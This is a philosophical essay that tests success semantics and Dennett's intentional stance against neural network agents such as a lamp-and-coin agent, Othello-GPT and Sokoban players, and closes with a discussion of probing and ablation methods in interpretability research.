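Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, gives the example of someone who believes that a nearby shop is a bakery. If they want bread, the belief leads them to walk there. If they want a recipe, it leads them to phone a friend who works there. The success of both actions depends on the shop being a bakery. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, stress that the content is this constant condition and not the results, which vary with the desire. They add that the principle covers actions the belief *would* cause as well as those it does cause, so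 a false belief doesn't become true because it happens to lead to success once.

If we assume for now that the lamp-and-coin agent wants the coin, the principle implies that S means *the coin is on the left*. This is because S leads the agent to open the left door, which gets the coin if the coin is there. S is therefore false in 5 per cent of the episodes in which it is active. (If we also count S's inactivity as a state that means *the coin is on the right*, there is an error in 5 per cent of all episodes.) Millikan's theory gave S the same content, but success semantics also gives that content to S in the hand-built copy of the agent, since the copy would act in the same way.

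Dretske's strict definition favoured the lamp. Both he and Whyte require a guarantee, but in different places:

| Candidate content | Probability that it is true, given that S is active | Probability of finding the coin on the left, given that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is on the left | 1 | 0.95 |
| The coin is on the left | 0.95 | 1 |

Dretske needs a 1 in the middle column and Whyte needs a 1 in the last.

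Because Whyte refers to *any* desire, his theory can also separate contents that Millikan's had trouble with, such as "the coin is on the left" and "the left door pays 1". An agent could have a second input that tells it whether to seek or avoid the coin, and be rewarded accordingly. When S is active, this agent goes left to seek the coin and right to avoid it. If the coin is on the left, both actions succeed, but the left door pays only when the agent is seeking the coin. The original agent has only one goal, so its behavior doesn't separate the two contents.

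More goals don't always help, though. Suppose the second goal were to open the door under the lamp. S would then lead the agent left whichever goal it had, and success for both goals would be guaranteed only if the lamp and the coin were both on the left.

### Beliefs and desires in a circle

Whyte's principle explains what a belief means in terms of what would fulfil the agent's desires. It doesn't explain what makes a desire a desire for bread, for example. The natural answer is that a desire is for whatever the actions it causes would bring about if the beliefs behind them were true, but then each explanation presupposes the other.

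Circularity of this kind isn't always a problem, since we can sometimes define several things at once by how they interact. Shojaeenejad argues that the two principles contain too little for this to work. They specify only that two kinds of state jointly produce behaviour that makes one kind "fulfilled" when the other is "true", which doesn't determine which kind is belief and which is desire.

In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle by finding some basic desires whose content doesn't depend on beliefs. He started from Bertrand Russell's idea that a desire goes away when you get what you want. Other things can make a desire go away too, however. A glass of sour milk might end your desire for food, but sour milk isn't what you wanted. Whyte's answer was that getting what you want also makes you more likely to do the same thing the next time you have the desire. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on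 desire fulfilment conditions*, sets out the resulting account roughly as follows. A desire *D* is for an outcome *G* if

1. *D* causes an action *A*, *A* brings about *G*, and *G* makes *D* cease
2. *D*'s ceasing in this way makes *D* more likely to cause *A* in future.

Sour milk meets the first condition but not the second. Shojaeenejad explains that Whyte meant both conditions counterfactually, so *G* only has to be something that *would* have these effects. A creature that began to exist a moment ago could therefore already want something.

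Once the content of some basic desires is known, Whyte's principle gives the content of the beliefs that combine with them to cause action. Those beliefs can then be used to work out the content of further desires, including some whose satisfaction could never reinforce an action, such as the wish to be cremated.

Chandler objects that this second stage cannot begin. Whyte's principle requires us to consider every desire with which a belief could combine. If a belief combines only with basic desires, it tells us nothing about any others. If it also combines with other desires, we must know what those are desires for before we can work out what the belief means. One could reply that the basic desires alone fix a belief's content, and that the other desires must fit that content. But this would reduce the variety of desires that the principle relies on to distinguish "the coin is on the left"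 from "the left door pays".

### Real cherries and imitation ones

Whyte saw two problems with his own account of basic desires. Suppose you want to have some cherries, and someone slips a few into your bag without your noticing. You have what you wanted, but the desire remains and nothing you did is reinforced. Or suppose you want to eat real cherries and unknowingly buy convincing imitations. You don't get what you wanted, but after you eat them the desire goes away and you are more likely to return to the same stall.

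Whyte's repair was to consider only what would happen under normal conditions. To specify these, he proposed that the outcome must go on having both effects however much the agent's perception improved. With sharper senses, you would notice the cherries in your bag and recognise the imitations. "Normal" can't mean *usual*, because people might usually be fooled. It also can't mean the conditions under which a desire goes away exactly when the person gets what they want, because we would have to know what they want to identify those conditions.

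Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is still circular, because what counts as an improvement depends on what you want. Shojaeenejad considers the reply that an improvement is an ability to tell more states of the world apart. This doesn't seem to be enough. What you would do if you could tell real cherries from imitations is relevant to whether you want cherries, but what you would do if you could distinguish microscopic events isn't, and it is hard to explain the difference without mentioning that you want cherries. Better senses might also change the desire, for instance by making you too fussy to enjoy most cherries.

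Shojaeenejad defends a later proposal that begins with inclinations towards one's own sensations, such as an inclination to experience a certain taste. Imitation cherries fulfil an inclination for a cherry-like taste just as well as real ones. The taste also has its effect whether or not you form a belief about having it. Whyte's two conditions then work without mention of normal conditions. The simplest beliefs get their content from what would bring about the right sensations, those beliefs give content to further desires, and so on upwards. Caring whether a cherry is real comes at a higher level, because it requires some grasp of what causes the taste.

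This seems the most promising way out of the circle for animals and people. But it rests on facts about what goes on inside the agent, and it is far from clear that a game-playing network has anything like a taste for coins.

### What a reward-trained agent wants

The cherry cases come out differently for the lamp-and-coin agent. Its reward depends on where the coin is, whatever the agent observes, so during training a coin strengthens the link from S to the left door whether or not the agent notices it. An imitation does not strengthen the link if the environment's program doesn't count it as a coin. Whyte's second condition picks out the coin without reference to normal conditions.

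His first condition fits the agent less well. No state inside the agent ceases because the agent found the coin, since the episode ends after one door, whatever is behind it.

A desire also has to help cause behaviour. The reward can't help cause the agent to open a door, because it arrives only afterwards. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, point out that the function that computes rewards is technically outside the agent, which can influence its rewards only by acting. They also deny that reward signals have satisfaction conditions, which desires do have.

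Letting the current reward define success has another odd result. Suppose that after training, someone changes the program to give a reward of 1 for opening an empty door. When S is active, going left now earns a reward exactly when the coin is on the right. S would therefore now mean *the coin is on the right*, although nothing in the agent has changed. It seems more natural to say that the agent is still going after coins but is no longer rewarded for finding them.

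The agent's value estimate, its forecast of the total reward to come, may be a better candidate. Rusanen and colleagues treat such estimates as representing goals in terms of expected outcomes. This is somewhat plausible for an agent that compares the estimates for several actions and takes the highest, since the estimates then determine which outcome it pursues. But a value estimate can be too high or too low, which makes it look more like a belief about future reward. The rule of taking the highest estimate is the part that resembles a desire. In the Sokoban agents, a separate output chooses the moves, not the value estimate.

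The remaining possibility is that nothing inside the agent functions as a desire. Ramsey's chicken did not need one, because his account refers only to which actions are useful. We could likewise say that S has a success condition because its action either finds the coin or doesn't. But something has to make finding the coin count as success, and the obvious candidate is the reward used to train the agent. Content would then depend on the agent's history, which success semantics was supposed to avoid.

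A reward scheme also doesn't determine how much reward counts as success. Whyte's principle treats success as all or nothing, while most rewards come in degrees. Under the usual Sokoban scheme, for example, taking ten more steps to solve a level reduces the reward by a tenth of a point. Suppose a state sends a box along the longer of two workable routes. The state is true if success means solving the level, because the route leads to a target, but false if success means earning as much reward as possible, because a shorter route was available.

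Rusanen and colleagues argue more broadly that the internal states of reinforcement learning systems exist to find opportunities for successful action, not to describe the world correctly. An algorithm may represent its environment in whatever way helps it collect reward. They contrast these states with the frog's "fly detector", which philosophers have usually treated as the model case of a representation.

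They are right that nothing in training checks S directly against the position of the coin. On success semantics, S can still be true or false about the coin. The theory derives truth from success, so a state that exists only to earn reward is correct when the condition for earning it holds. Their argument does count against expecting such a state to preserve everything in the observation. S leaves out whatever makes no difference to which door the agent should open.

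### A policy whose weights no longer change

Once the weights are frozen after training, finding a coin doesn't change what the lamp-and-coin agent does in the next episode, so nothing meets Whyte's second condition any more.

Reading the condition counterfactually removes the need for past reinforcement, but it doesn't help, because the counterfactual is false for a frozen agent: if it were to find the coin, it would be no more likely to go left next time. Taken literally, the account implies that a frozen agent has no basic desires and that none of its states has any content. S would have lost its meaning at the last update, even though the agent behaves exactly as before. This is hard to accept, since a person who could no longer form new habits would presumably still want cherries.

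A defender of Whyte could ask instead what would happen if training were switched back on. But the answer depends on the rule for updating the weights, which isn't part of the network. Finding coins would reinforce the agent's behaviour if the original training resumed, but finding nothing would reinforce it if someone connected the network to a program that rewards empty doors. The only reason to insist on the original program would be its role in the agent's past.

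One could also count the network and its training program as a single system, with desires that the network alone does not have. But this system differs from an animal. Rusanen and colleagues note that sugar is usually rewarding to a capuchin monkey but not to a cat, because of differences between the animals. Whatever makes sugar rewarding is part of the monkey, whereas a network can be copied to another computer without the program that rewarded it for coins.

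An agent with a memory might avoid the problem. Suppose its activations carried over from one episode to the next, and finding a coin on the left changed them so that the agent was more likely to go left again. Its behaviour could then be reinforced even with every weight frozen. The lamp-and-coin agent has no such memory, so this doesn't help with S.

The first condition applies better to a frozen network, because activations still change from step to step. In a Sokoban agent, researchers could look for a state that leads it to push a particular box and check whether the state ceases once the box is on a target. They could also create versions of the cherry cases by altering the agent's observation so that the box only appears to be on the target, or by hiding from the agent that the box has arrived. If the state depends on where the box appears to be rather than where it is, the agent is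 more like someone who wants a cherry-like taste than someone who wants cherries.

However, experiments of this kind could not replace the second condition, because the state might also cease when the box gets stuck in a corner. As in the sour milk problem, the first condition alone would then count a stuck box as something the agent wanted.

### True beliefs and locked cupboards

Even if we knew what an agent wanted, success would depend on more than one belief. You may be right that the biscuits are in the cupboard but fail to get any because you are wrong about where the cupboard is. Simon Blackburn presses this objection. Whyte responds by applying his principle first to the whole set of beliefs behind an action, then working out what each belief contributes by comparing the many sets it belongs to. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, likens this to solving simultaneous equations.

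Robert Brandom's 1994 objection is harder to answer. Even if all your beliefs are true, they don't guarantee success, since the action may fail because of something you never thought about. For example, you know where the cupboard is and that the biscuits are in it, but somebody has locked it.

Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and that this belief was false. Nanay argues that this reply fails on either reading of the extra belief. If it is supposed to be one that people need in order to act, there is little reason to think they have it. You wouldn't go to the cupboard if you believed it was locked, but it doesn't follow that you believe it is unlocked. If the belief is instead defined as whatever would guarantee success when added to the others, the principle becomes true by definition and uninformative about content.

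We can look for the extra belief in a simple network. If the left door in the lamp-and-coin agent's environment sometimes jams, the agent can get nothing even when S is active and the coin is on the left. We know everything about this agent, and no state in it corresponds to *the door isn't jammed*.

Dokic and Engel defend Whyte's guarantee by treating most of these beliefs as implicit. Someone who succeeds in drinking from a glass is thereby in a position to know that it wasn't glued to the table, even if the thought never occurred to them. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) replies that this applies only when the action succeeds. To save the guarantee, Dokic and Engel would need to find a false belief when the action fails.

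Nanay prefers to give up the guarantee and return to an account closer to Ramsey's chicken example. He limits the theory to the states that directly guide an action, which he calls pragmatic representations. To pick up an apple, you have to represent its position, size and weight in a way that guides your hand.

He argues that these states are not beliefs, using the example of goggles that shift everything the wearer sees to the left. People wearing them at first throw a basketball to the left of the basket, then learn with practice to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout, so something else must be guiding the throw.

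Nanay holds that such a state is correct under the conditions that make its action more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in the agent's mind. So you may have represented the apple's position correctly even if the apple explodes when you touch it.

S looks like an ideal case for success semantics, since it only guides one action. But if content only has to make success more likely, rather than guarantee it, the lamp's position is again a candidate for what S represents. Suppose researchers switch S on by hand, so that the agent goes left wherever the lamp is. It finds the coin 95 per cent of the time if the lamp is on the left and 5 per cent of the time if the lamp is on the right. *The lamp is on the left* therefore raises the probability of success, as does *the coin is on the left*, which raises it from 0 to 100 per cent.

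We could choose whichever condition raises the probability most, which in the original environment would be the coin. But if doors can jam, *the coin is on the left and the door isn't jammed* raises it further, so the content would include the absence of one of Brandom's obstacles. González de Prado Salas argues more generally that unforeseen obstacles remain a problem for Nanay's version.

### What success would be for Othello-GPT

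Othello-GPT earns no reward. If it acts at all, its action is to assign probabilities to moves.

One could define a network's success as giving a high probability to the next move. In games made of random legal moves, no fact about the board can guarantee success in this sense, because even the best possible predictor can't identify the next move.

A more suitable standard is that the network should spread all its probability over the legal moves. A correct representation of the board then guarantees success, provided the later layers apply the rules properly. The "mine" state for C3 gets its content from what it contributes across many positions, as in Nanay's simultaneous equations. The single-square edits come close to checking these equations one at a time.

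Nanay's own version suits individual squares less well, because it requires a correct state to help no matter what the other states are. But in Othello, errors can cancel out. Suppose the discs on C3, D3 and F3 are theirs, the disc on E3 is mine, and B3 and G3 are empty. I can play on B3, trapping two discs, or on G3, trapping one.

| What the network represents | C3 | D3 | E3 | F3 | Does B3 look legal? | Does G3 look legal? |
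|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true row | theirs | theirs | mine | theirs | yes | yes |
| D3 and E3 both wrong | theirs | mine | theirs | theirs | yes | yes |
| Only E3 wrong | theirs | theirs | theirs | theirs | no | no |

A network that is wrong about both D3 and E3 gets both moves right. If we correct only its state for D3, it gets both moves wrong, at least if these moves trap nothing in other directions. So being right about D3 can raise or lower the chance of success, depending on what else the network has wrong. At best, Nanay's account applies to the network's state for the whole board.

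This does not explain why legality should be the standard. Nothing in the network corresponds to wanting legal moves, and appealing to what training favoured would again rely on history. We could instead appeal to the desires of the people who use the network. One person might use it to choose a legal move and another to catch opponents who cheat. They would act differently on the same output, but for both of them it is reliable only if the network represents the board correctly. On this reading, the desires that Whyte's principle requires belong to the users, so the states of a copy of Othello-GPT that nobody uses would have no content.

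## Dennett: belief as a real pattern in behaviour

Success semantics had trouble with desires because it was hard to find anything in a game-playing network that counts as wanting a coin or a legal move. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires if crediting the whole system with them is a good way to predict what it does, so he doesn't look for such a state. Whether anything inside the system matches each belief is a further question.

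### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how a person might predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. They could take what he calls the *physical stance* and apply the laws of nature to the state of its circuits. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. They could instead take the *design stance* and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. The best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. An opponent could do better by taking the *intentional stance*, which means working out the most rational move, given the goals of chess and the computer's information, and expecting the computer to make it.

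Each shortcut adds an assumption that can fail. The design stance assumes that a thing works as designed, so it can't predict what an alarm clock will do when filled with liquid helium. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so it fails where a program has a weakness. Working through a network's weights by hand would be a detailed version of the design stance, since it ignores the chips that do the arithmetic.

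Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how to choose which beliefs and desires to attribute to a system. We attribute those it ought to have. The beliefs it ought to have are mostly truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. We start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lower our estimate when it behaves less rationally than that. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as trust in someone who lied. The resulting predictions are often inexact. In a typical chess position, perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves have some merit, and we may not be able to predict from the intentional stance which of these the computer will choose.

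Dennett does not count everything as a believer. We could predict that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. But we already knew that the lectern would do nothing, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power, and Dennett excludes it for that reason. He does count thermostats as believers of a minimal kind.

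### When a pattern is real

Prediction works only if there is a regularity to exploit. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses an idea from the mathematics of randomness to explain what makes a regularity real. He prints six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program makes five black bars in each frame by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, then adds random noise, more to some frames than to others.

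Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern in the frame as real if a shorter description of the frame exists, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. One such description gives the bars and then lists the exceptions.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the dots are the wrong colour. It takes nearly 10 bits to pick out one dot from 900, so listing the 90 exceptions by number costs about 883 bits and saves almost nothing. A better code takes advantage of the fact that exceptions are rare. It spends −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits on each dot that fits the bars and −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.322 bits on each dot that doesn't:

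810 × 0.152 + 90 × 3.322 ≈ 422 bits

Describing the bars themselves adds a little more. The same calculation for other amounts of noise gives:

| Dots of the wrong colour | Cost of the exceptions | Saving on 900 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 bits | 827 bits |
| 10% | 422 bits | 478 bits |
| 25% | 730 bits | 170 bits |
| 50% | 900 bits | none |

At 50 per cent, knowing about the bars doesn't help. Dennett is reluctant to say that such a frame contains a hidden bar pattern, even though the same program printed it. So, unlike a function on Millikan's theory, a pattern of this kind doesn't depend on how the thing came about.

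Dennett also holds that two people can find different patterns in the same data and that both patterns can be real. In his example, Jones bets on the next dot using the simple bars and accepts many errors. Brown has noticed some order in what Jones treats as noise, and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown wins more often, but Jones can bet faster and may make just as much money.

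### A chess player made of dots

Dennett connects the dot patterns to beliefs using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game has a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it is off.

Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly, but some configurations are easier to describe at a higher level. A "glider" is a group of five cells that reappears a little further along the diagonal every four steps, and an "eater" can destroy it. It is natural to say that the glider moves, although no cell does. Predicting what gliders and eaters will do is much quicker than calculating every cell, though stray debris can spoil the prediction.

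In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of such parts and run a chess program on it. One estimate puts the size of a machine containing such a computer at about ten trillion cells. An observer who knew which configurations stood for which chess moves could predict a later state of the grid by working out white's best move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

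The example helps in thinking about neural networks because nothing in the grid is hidden. Researchers likewise have every weight and activation of Othello-GPT and can calculate exactly what it will do. If Dennett is right about the grid, having this complete description doesn't show that the network has no beliefs.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett's best-known example of a belief without a matching inner state comes from a conversation in the 1970s. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no explicit rule to that effect. The habit resulted from many parts of the program working together. Dennett later credits the same belief to an imaginary person called Ella.

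Jerry Fodor replied in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987). *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (Dennett 1988) describes him as holding that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents and a causal role. Fodor's slogan was that there is no intentional causation without explicit representation. He allowed that a system may follow rules that are not written down inside it, as long as it explicitly represents the information it applies them to. "Get the queen out early" would then be a rule the program conforms to, not one of its thoughts.

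Othello-GPT illustrates the difference between Fodor's view and Dennett's. Researchers have found states for who holds each square, and these are the kind of state Fodor requires. They have not found a state for the rule that trapped discs change colour, which may be built into the weights. If so, on Fodor's view the network could have a thought about square C3 but none about the rule. Dennett could credit it with both beliefs if both help to predict its moves.

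Dennett uses a second set of frames to answer Fodor, whose position has some appeal because it would be surprising if behaviour looked orderly without a similar order inside. Dennett scatters black dots around five evenly spaced centres, then repeatedly picks a small strip three dots high and gives the whole strip its majority colour. Fairly sharp bars gradually emerge, although no step specifies where a bar should begin or end. Natural selection and learning might similarly produce behaviour that fits a rule without storing the rule.

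On Dennett's view, a failed probe doesn't show that a network lacks a belief. When AlphaZero learned Hex, its play showed that it could use certain patterns before linear probes became good at detecting them. Dennett would say that it already knew about the patterns, provided that saying so helped to predict its moves.

A successful probe doesn't establish a belief either. Dennett holds that an internal feature can be a representation only because it helps regulate the behaviour of a system that the intentional stance already fits. In the Sokoban agent, the state that encodes which box it will move next was easy to read with a probe, but editing that state rarely changed what the agent did, so it is a poor candidate for a representation in Dennett's sense.

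Dennett accepts that there could be a matching pattern inside. He distinguishes the claim that beliefs describe a real pattern in behaviour, which he thinks is beyond doubt for people, from the claim that a similar pattern in the brain produces it. In 1981 he expected some version of the second claim to turn out true but thought the evidence was far from overwhelming. The probes and edits supply evidence that a similar pattern inside Othello-GPT produces its behaviour.

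### What a belief saves and what it costs

To decide whether a game agent has beliefs, a follower of Dennett would compare several descriptions of its play. One way to do this is to add the length of each description to the cost of correcting its predictions:

total cost = length of the description + Σ −log₂ P(move played)

Here P is the probability that the description assigns to the move the agent made. Suppose a chess network has 25 million weights, stored at 16 bits each, and always plays its top-ranked move. It has 36 legal moves in each position, and the intentional stance narrows these to six equally likely moves, which always include the one the network plays.

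| Description | Cost of stating it | Cost of 40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| It plays legal moves | The rules of chess | 207 bits |
| It wants to win and knows the position | The rules, the goal and a way to judge moves | 103 bits |
| The weights | 400 million bits | 0 bits |

Describing a game from the intentional stance takes about 100 fewer bits than describing it with the rules alone. The weights predict every move, but on these figures they become the shorter description only after almost four million games. The best description therefore depends partly on how much behaviour there is to describe.

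A list of heuristics would fall in between. "It gets its queen out early" takes perhaps a few dozen bits to state, and is worth including if it saves more bits than that over all the games. A long list of such habits might predict the network's moves better than the assumption that it plays well. If the habits had nothing to do with winning, we would have less reason to credit the network with wanting to win.

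Besides description length, Dennett cares about how much calculation a prediction takes. Nobody can predict a person by tracing their neurons, but a computer can run a small network in a fraction of a second. The intentional stance may therefore save no effort for someone who has the network's weights and knows the exact position. It is more useful for predicting that the network will win from a strong position, whatever the opponent plays, or for predicting the behaviour of another network that plays equally well with quite different weights.

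We also have to adjust the intentional stance to fit real agents. The Sokoban agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, as we would expect if it wants to finish quickly. But it solves more of the hard levels if it has a few extra steps before its first move, so we have to assume that it can't work everything out at once. The Hex program wastes moves on dead cells, which counts against crediting it with a desire to win quickly, but not against crediting it with a desire to win.

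The benefit of attributing beliefs is less clear for Othello-GPT. We can describe the version trained on random games almost perfectly by saying that it spreads its probability over the legal moves. An observer needs to know the board position to work out which moves are legal, but doesn't need to assume that the network knows it.

The interventions change this, because after an edit the network's moves fit a board that differs from the one its input describes. The rule about legal moves now gives the wrong predictions, while "It now believes that C3 is mine" gets nearly all of the moves right. So attributing a belief to the network can add a lot when we also want to predict edited games, even if it adds little to our predictions of ordinary ones.

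Even this might not be enough for a full psychology. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals. They find the evidence for such dispositions in language models suggestive but inconclusive.

### Formal versions of the stance

Several researchers have tried to make the intentional stance precise. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. They describe a *device* directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an *agent* by what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a system is an agent in light of its behaviour *B*:

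P(agent | *B*) = P(*B* | agent) P(agent) / [P(*B* | agent) P(agent) + P(*B* | device) P(device)]

They apply this to the paths of an object in a small grid world. The answer depends on how probable each kind of description was to begin with. If the best agent and device descriptions predict the same behaviour equally well, observing that behaviour doesn't change their relative probability.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) also considers internal states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters. The paper proposes checking whether a machine's states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden facts, and whether the machine acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal.

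In the lamp-and-coin example, the lamp is over the coin's door 95 per cent of the time, so we can interpret S as a 95 per cent belief that the coin is on the left when S is active, and a 5 per cent belief when it is inactive. The agent goes left in the first case and right in the second, which are the best choices given those beliefs, so it passes the test. But it would also pass if we took its goal to be opening the door under the lamp and interpreted S as certainty about where the lamp is.

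This test differs from Dennett's because it doesn't depend on whether the interpretation improves anyone's predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is similarly permissive, treating even thermostats as worth studying "as if" they were agents. It doesn't claim to capture all of Dennett's view. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that there are usually many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

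### The two-bitser

Even when a belief-like state has been found in a system, its content may depend on circumstances outside that system. Dennett (1988) argues this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* with the example of a vending machine, the "two-bitser", named after the slang for an American quarter. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a state Q and accepts the coin. Sometimes a worthless metal slug also puts it into Q, and we say that it has made a mistake.

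Now someone moves the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as the American quarter. The machine works exactly as before, but its owners want it to accept quarter-balboas. Q now means that there is a quarter-balboa in the slot, and it is mistaken when an American quarter causes it. On Dennett's view, how people design and use the machine determines which occurrences of Q are correct and which are mistaken.

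We can run a similar thought experiment on Othello-GPT. Reflecting Othello's starting position across the diagonal from A1 to H8 leaves it unchanged. The reflection swaps D3 with C4, for example, and turns every legal game into another legal game. Suppose a group of users takes every square name to refer to its mirror image. The network's predictions are as good for them as for anyone else. But the state that used to mean "D3 is mine" now means "C4 is mine", although the weights haven't changed.

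Millikan would probably object that the state's function comes from what it did in training, so the new users are merely putting it to a different use. Dennett accepts that a machine's history gives us a reason to describe it one way rather than another. But he denies that there is always a deeper fact about its function, so when two interpretations are equally well supported, neither is uniquely correct. He takes the same view of human beings, whose functions come from natural selection.

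People's thoughts can still be harder to reinterpret than Q. Dennett imagines gradually improving a thermostat. The original could just as well control the water level in a tank if someone connected it to different equipment. Then he gives it eyes, facts about geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to find another setting in which the same system would work. If Othello-GPT could see the board through a camera and place discs with a robot arm, the users' mirror-image convention would no longer fit what it did.

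### Are beliefs just useful fictions?

Critics often accuse Dennett of instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only a convenient tool for prediction. Robert Nozick suggested supporting this charge by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict everything we do from physics alone. They would not need to credit us with beliefs, so we might seem to be believers only from the point of view of less intelligent observers.

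Dennett replies that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. But they would miss something real if they didn't also see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

He also thinks that patterns of this kind have a causal role. A sign that reads "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people believe after reading it explains the difference better than its colour or lettering does. Dennett thinks that if we find a pattern that supports such predictions, we have found a cause. The edits to Othello-GPT are a similar case if we can predict their effects by treating them as changes to what the network believes about the board.

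His realism is still weaker than Fodor's. Suppose Brown and Jones interpret Ella slightly differently. Each predicts her behaviour well over many years, but they make different predictions about some of her important choices, and sometimes one is right and sometimes the other. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of them describes her real beliefs. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful for describing real forces, and leaves it to others to decide whether this makes him a realist.

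These answers deal fairly well with the objection that beliefs depend on the observer, but they are less convincing against someone who thinks the inner workings matter for their own sake. Suppose a program plays Othello by looking up each move in a table that happens to match Othello-GPT's outputs. In ordinary games, we could predict both programs' moves equally well by attributing the same beliefs to them. Dennett could reply that the table would respond differently to edits, but then whether the two share the same beliefs depends on whether we count edited games as part of the behaviour to be explained.

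### What the lamp-and-coin agent believes

The lamp-and-coin agent raises the same issue in a simpler form. An observer who can see the lamp can predict every choice with the rule "it opens the door under the lamp". The description "it wants the coin and believes that the lamp marks it" is longer and gives the same predictions. The intentional stance therefore adds no predictive power on these episodes, and there is little reason to credit the agent with a belief about the coin.

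Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, supports a stricter condition that leads to the same conclusion. He thinks that explanations by belief and desire are justified only when no single mechanism covers the same range of behaviour. Here one mechanism does, since the lamp activates S and S sends the agent left. An agent that could also find coins by following footprints or listening for a bell would meet this condition, because "it goes where the evidence suggests the coin is" would cover behaviour produced by several mechanisms.

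The result changes if the observer knows where the coin is but can't see the lamp. "It goes to the coin" is then right 95 per cent of the time. With this rule, recording the agent's choices in 1,000 episodes takes about 286 bits instead of 1,000. By the standard of the bar-code frames, this is a real pattern with 5 per cent noise. The pattern disappears if someone starts placing the lamp at random, but the rule about the lamp still works perfectly.

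Attributing beliefs to the agent is most useful if training continues. Suppose the lamp starts to appear over the wrong door 95 per cent of the time. The rule about the lamp predicts that the agent will keep following it. If we instead say that the agent wants the coin and will revise its belief about the lamp, we can predict that it will eventually learn to choose the other door. The reward-based update from the discussion of Dretske implies the same, since 2*q* − 1 is now −0.9.

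So for an agent with frozen weights, the simplest description mentions only the lamp, and S is at best the kind of state a thermostat has. If the episodes include further training, the best description is of a system that seeks the coin. S then counts as its belief that the coin is on the left, and this belief is false when the lamp is on the left and the coin is on the right. The same is true of the hand-built copy, because it would behave the same way in all these episodes. This fits Dennett's objection to Dretske's learning requirement.

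## Which view separates representation from mere correlation?

A probe can succeed for several reasons unrelated to representation. It may be powerful enough to compute the fact itself, or the fact may be easy to read from the input. The network may also carry information about the fact without using it. Researchers have developed checks for each possibility, and the theories of content differ over which checks a state must pass.

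### Checking the probe

The simplest check is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, or on the raw input. If the probe does equally well there, training did nothing to make the fact available. The Othello board passes this check, but the paddle in Breakout fails it, because a probe can locate the paddle just as well from the pixels.

This comparison doesn't show how much the probe itself contributes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure that. They worked with language, where a typical probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In their control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Nothing about language predicts these labels, so they reasoned that a probe could learn them only by memorising. They then calculate

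selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The two checks can give different results. For one layer of an early language model called ELMo, a probe was about as accurate as a probe on random representations, but much more selective. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe relied on. For example, selectivity was low for ladders in Hex, even though the program clearly used them.

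Control tasks also have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same label in a control task, which makes the control a different kind of problem from the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task drops substantially when the activations come from a random model, so the score depends on the activations as well as the probe.

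That second criticism matters for Othello. Suppose we gave a random label to each of the 60 squares where the latest disc could have been placed. A linear probe would probably learn these labels perfectly, because the activation identifies the latest move and its 512 numbers are more than enough to separate 60 cases. Selectivity would then be close to zero, even though the board probe works on positions it has never seen and so can't have memorised them. For Othello, testing on new positions and comparing with an untrained network are better checks than selectivity.

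### Removing a fact

None of this bears on whether the network uses the fact. One way to find out is to remove the fact and see whether performance suffers. Given a probe direction *ŵ* of length 1, researchers often subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

They take a large drop in performance as a sign that the network needs the fact, and no drop as a sign that it doesn't.

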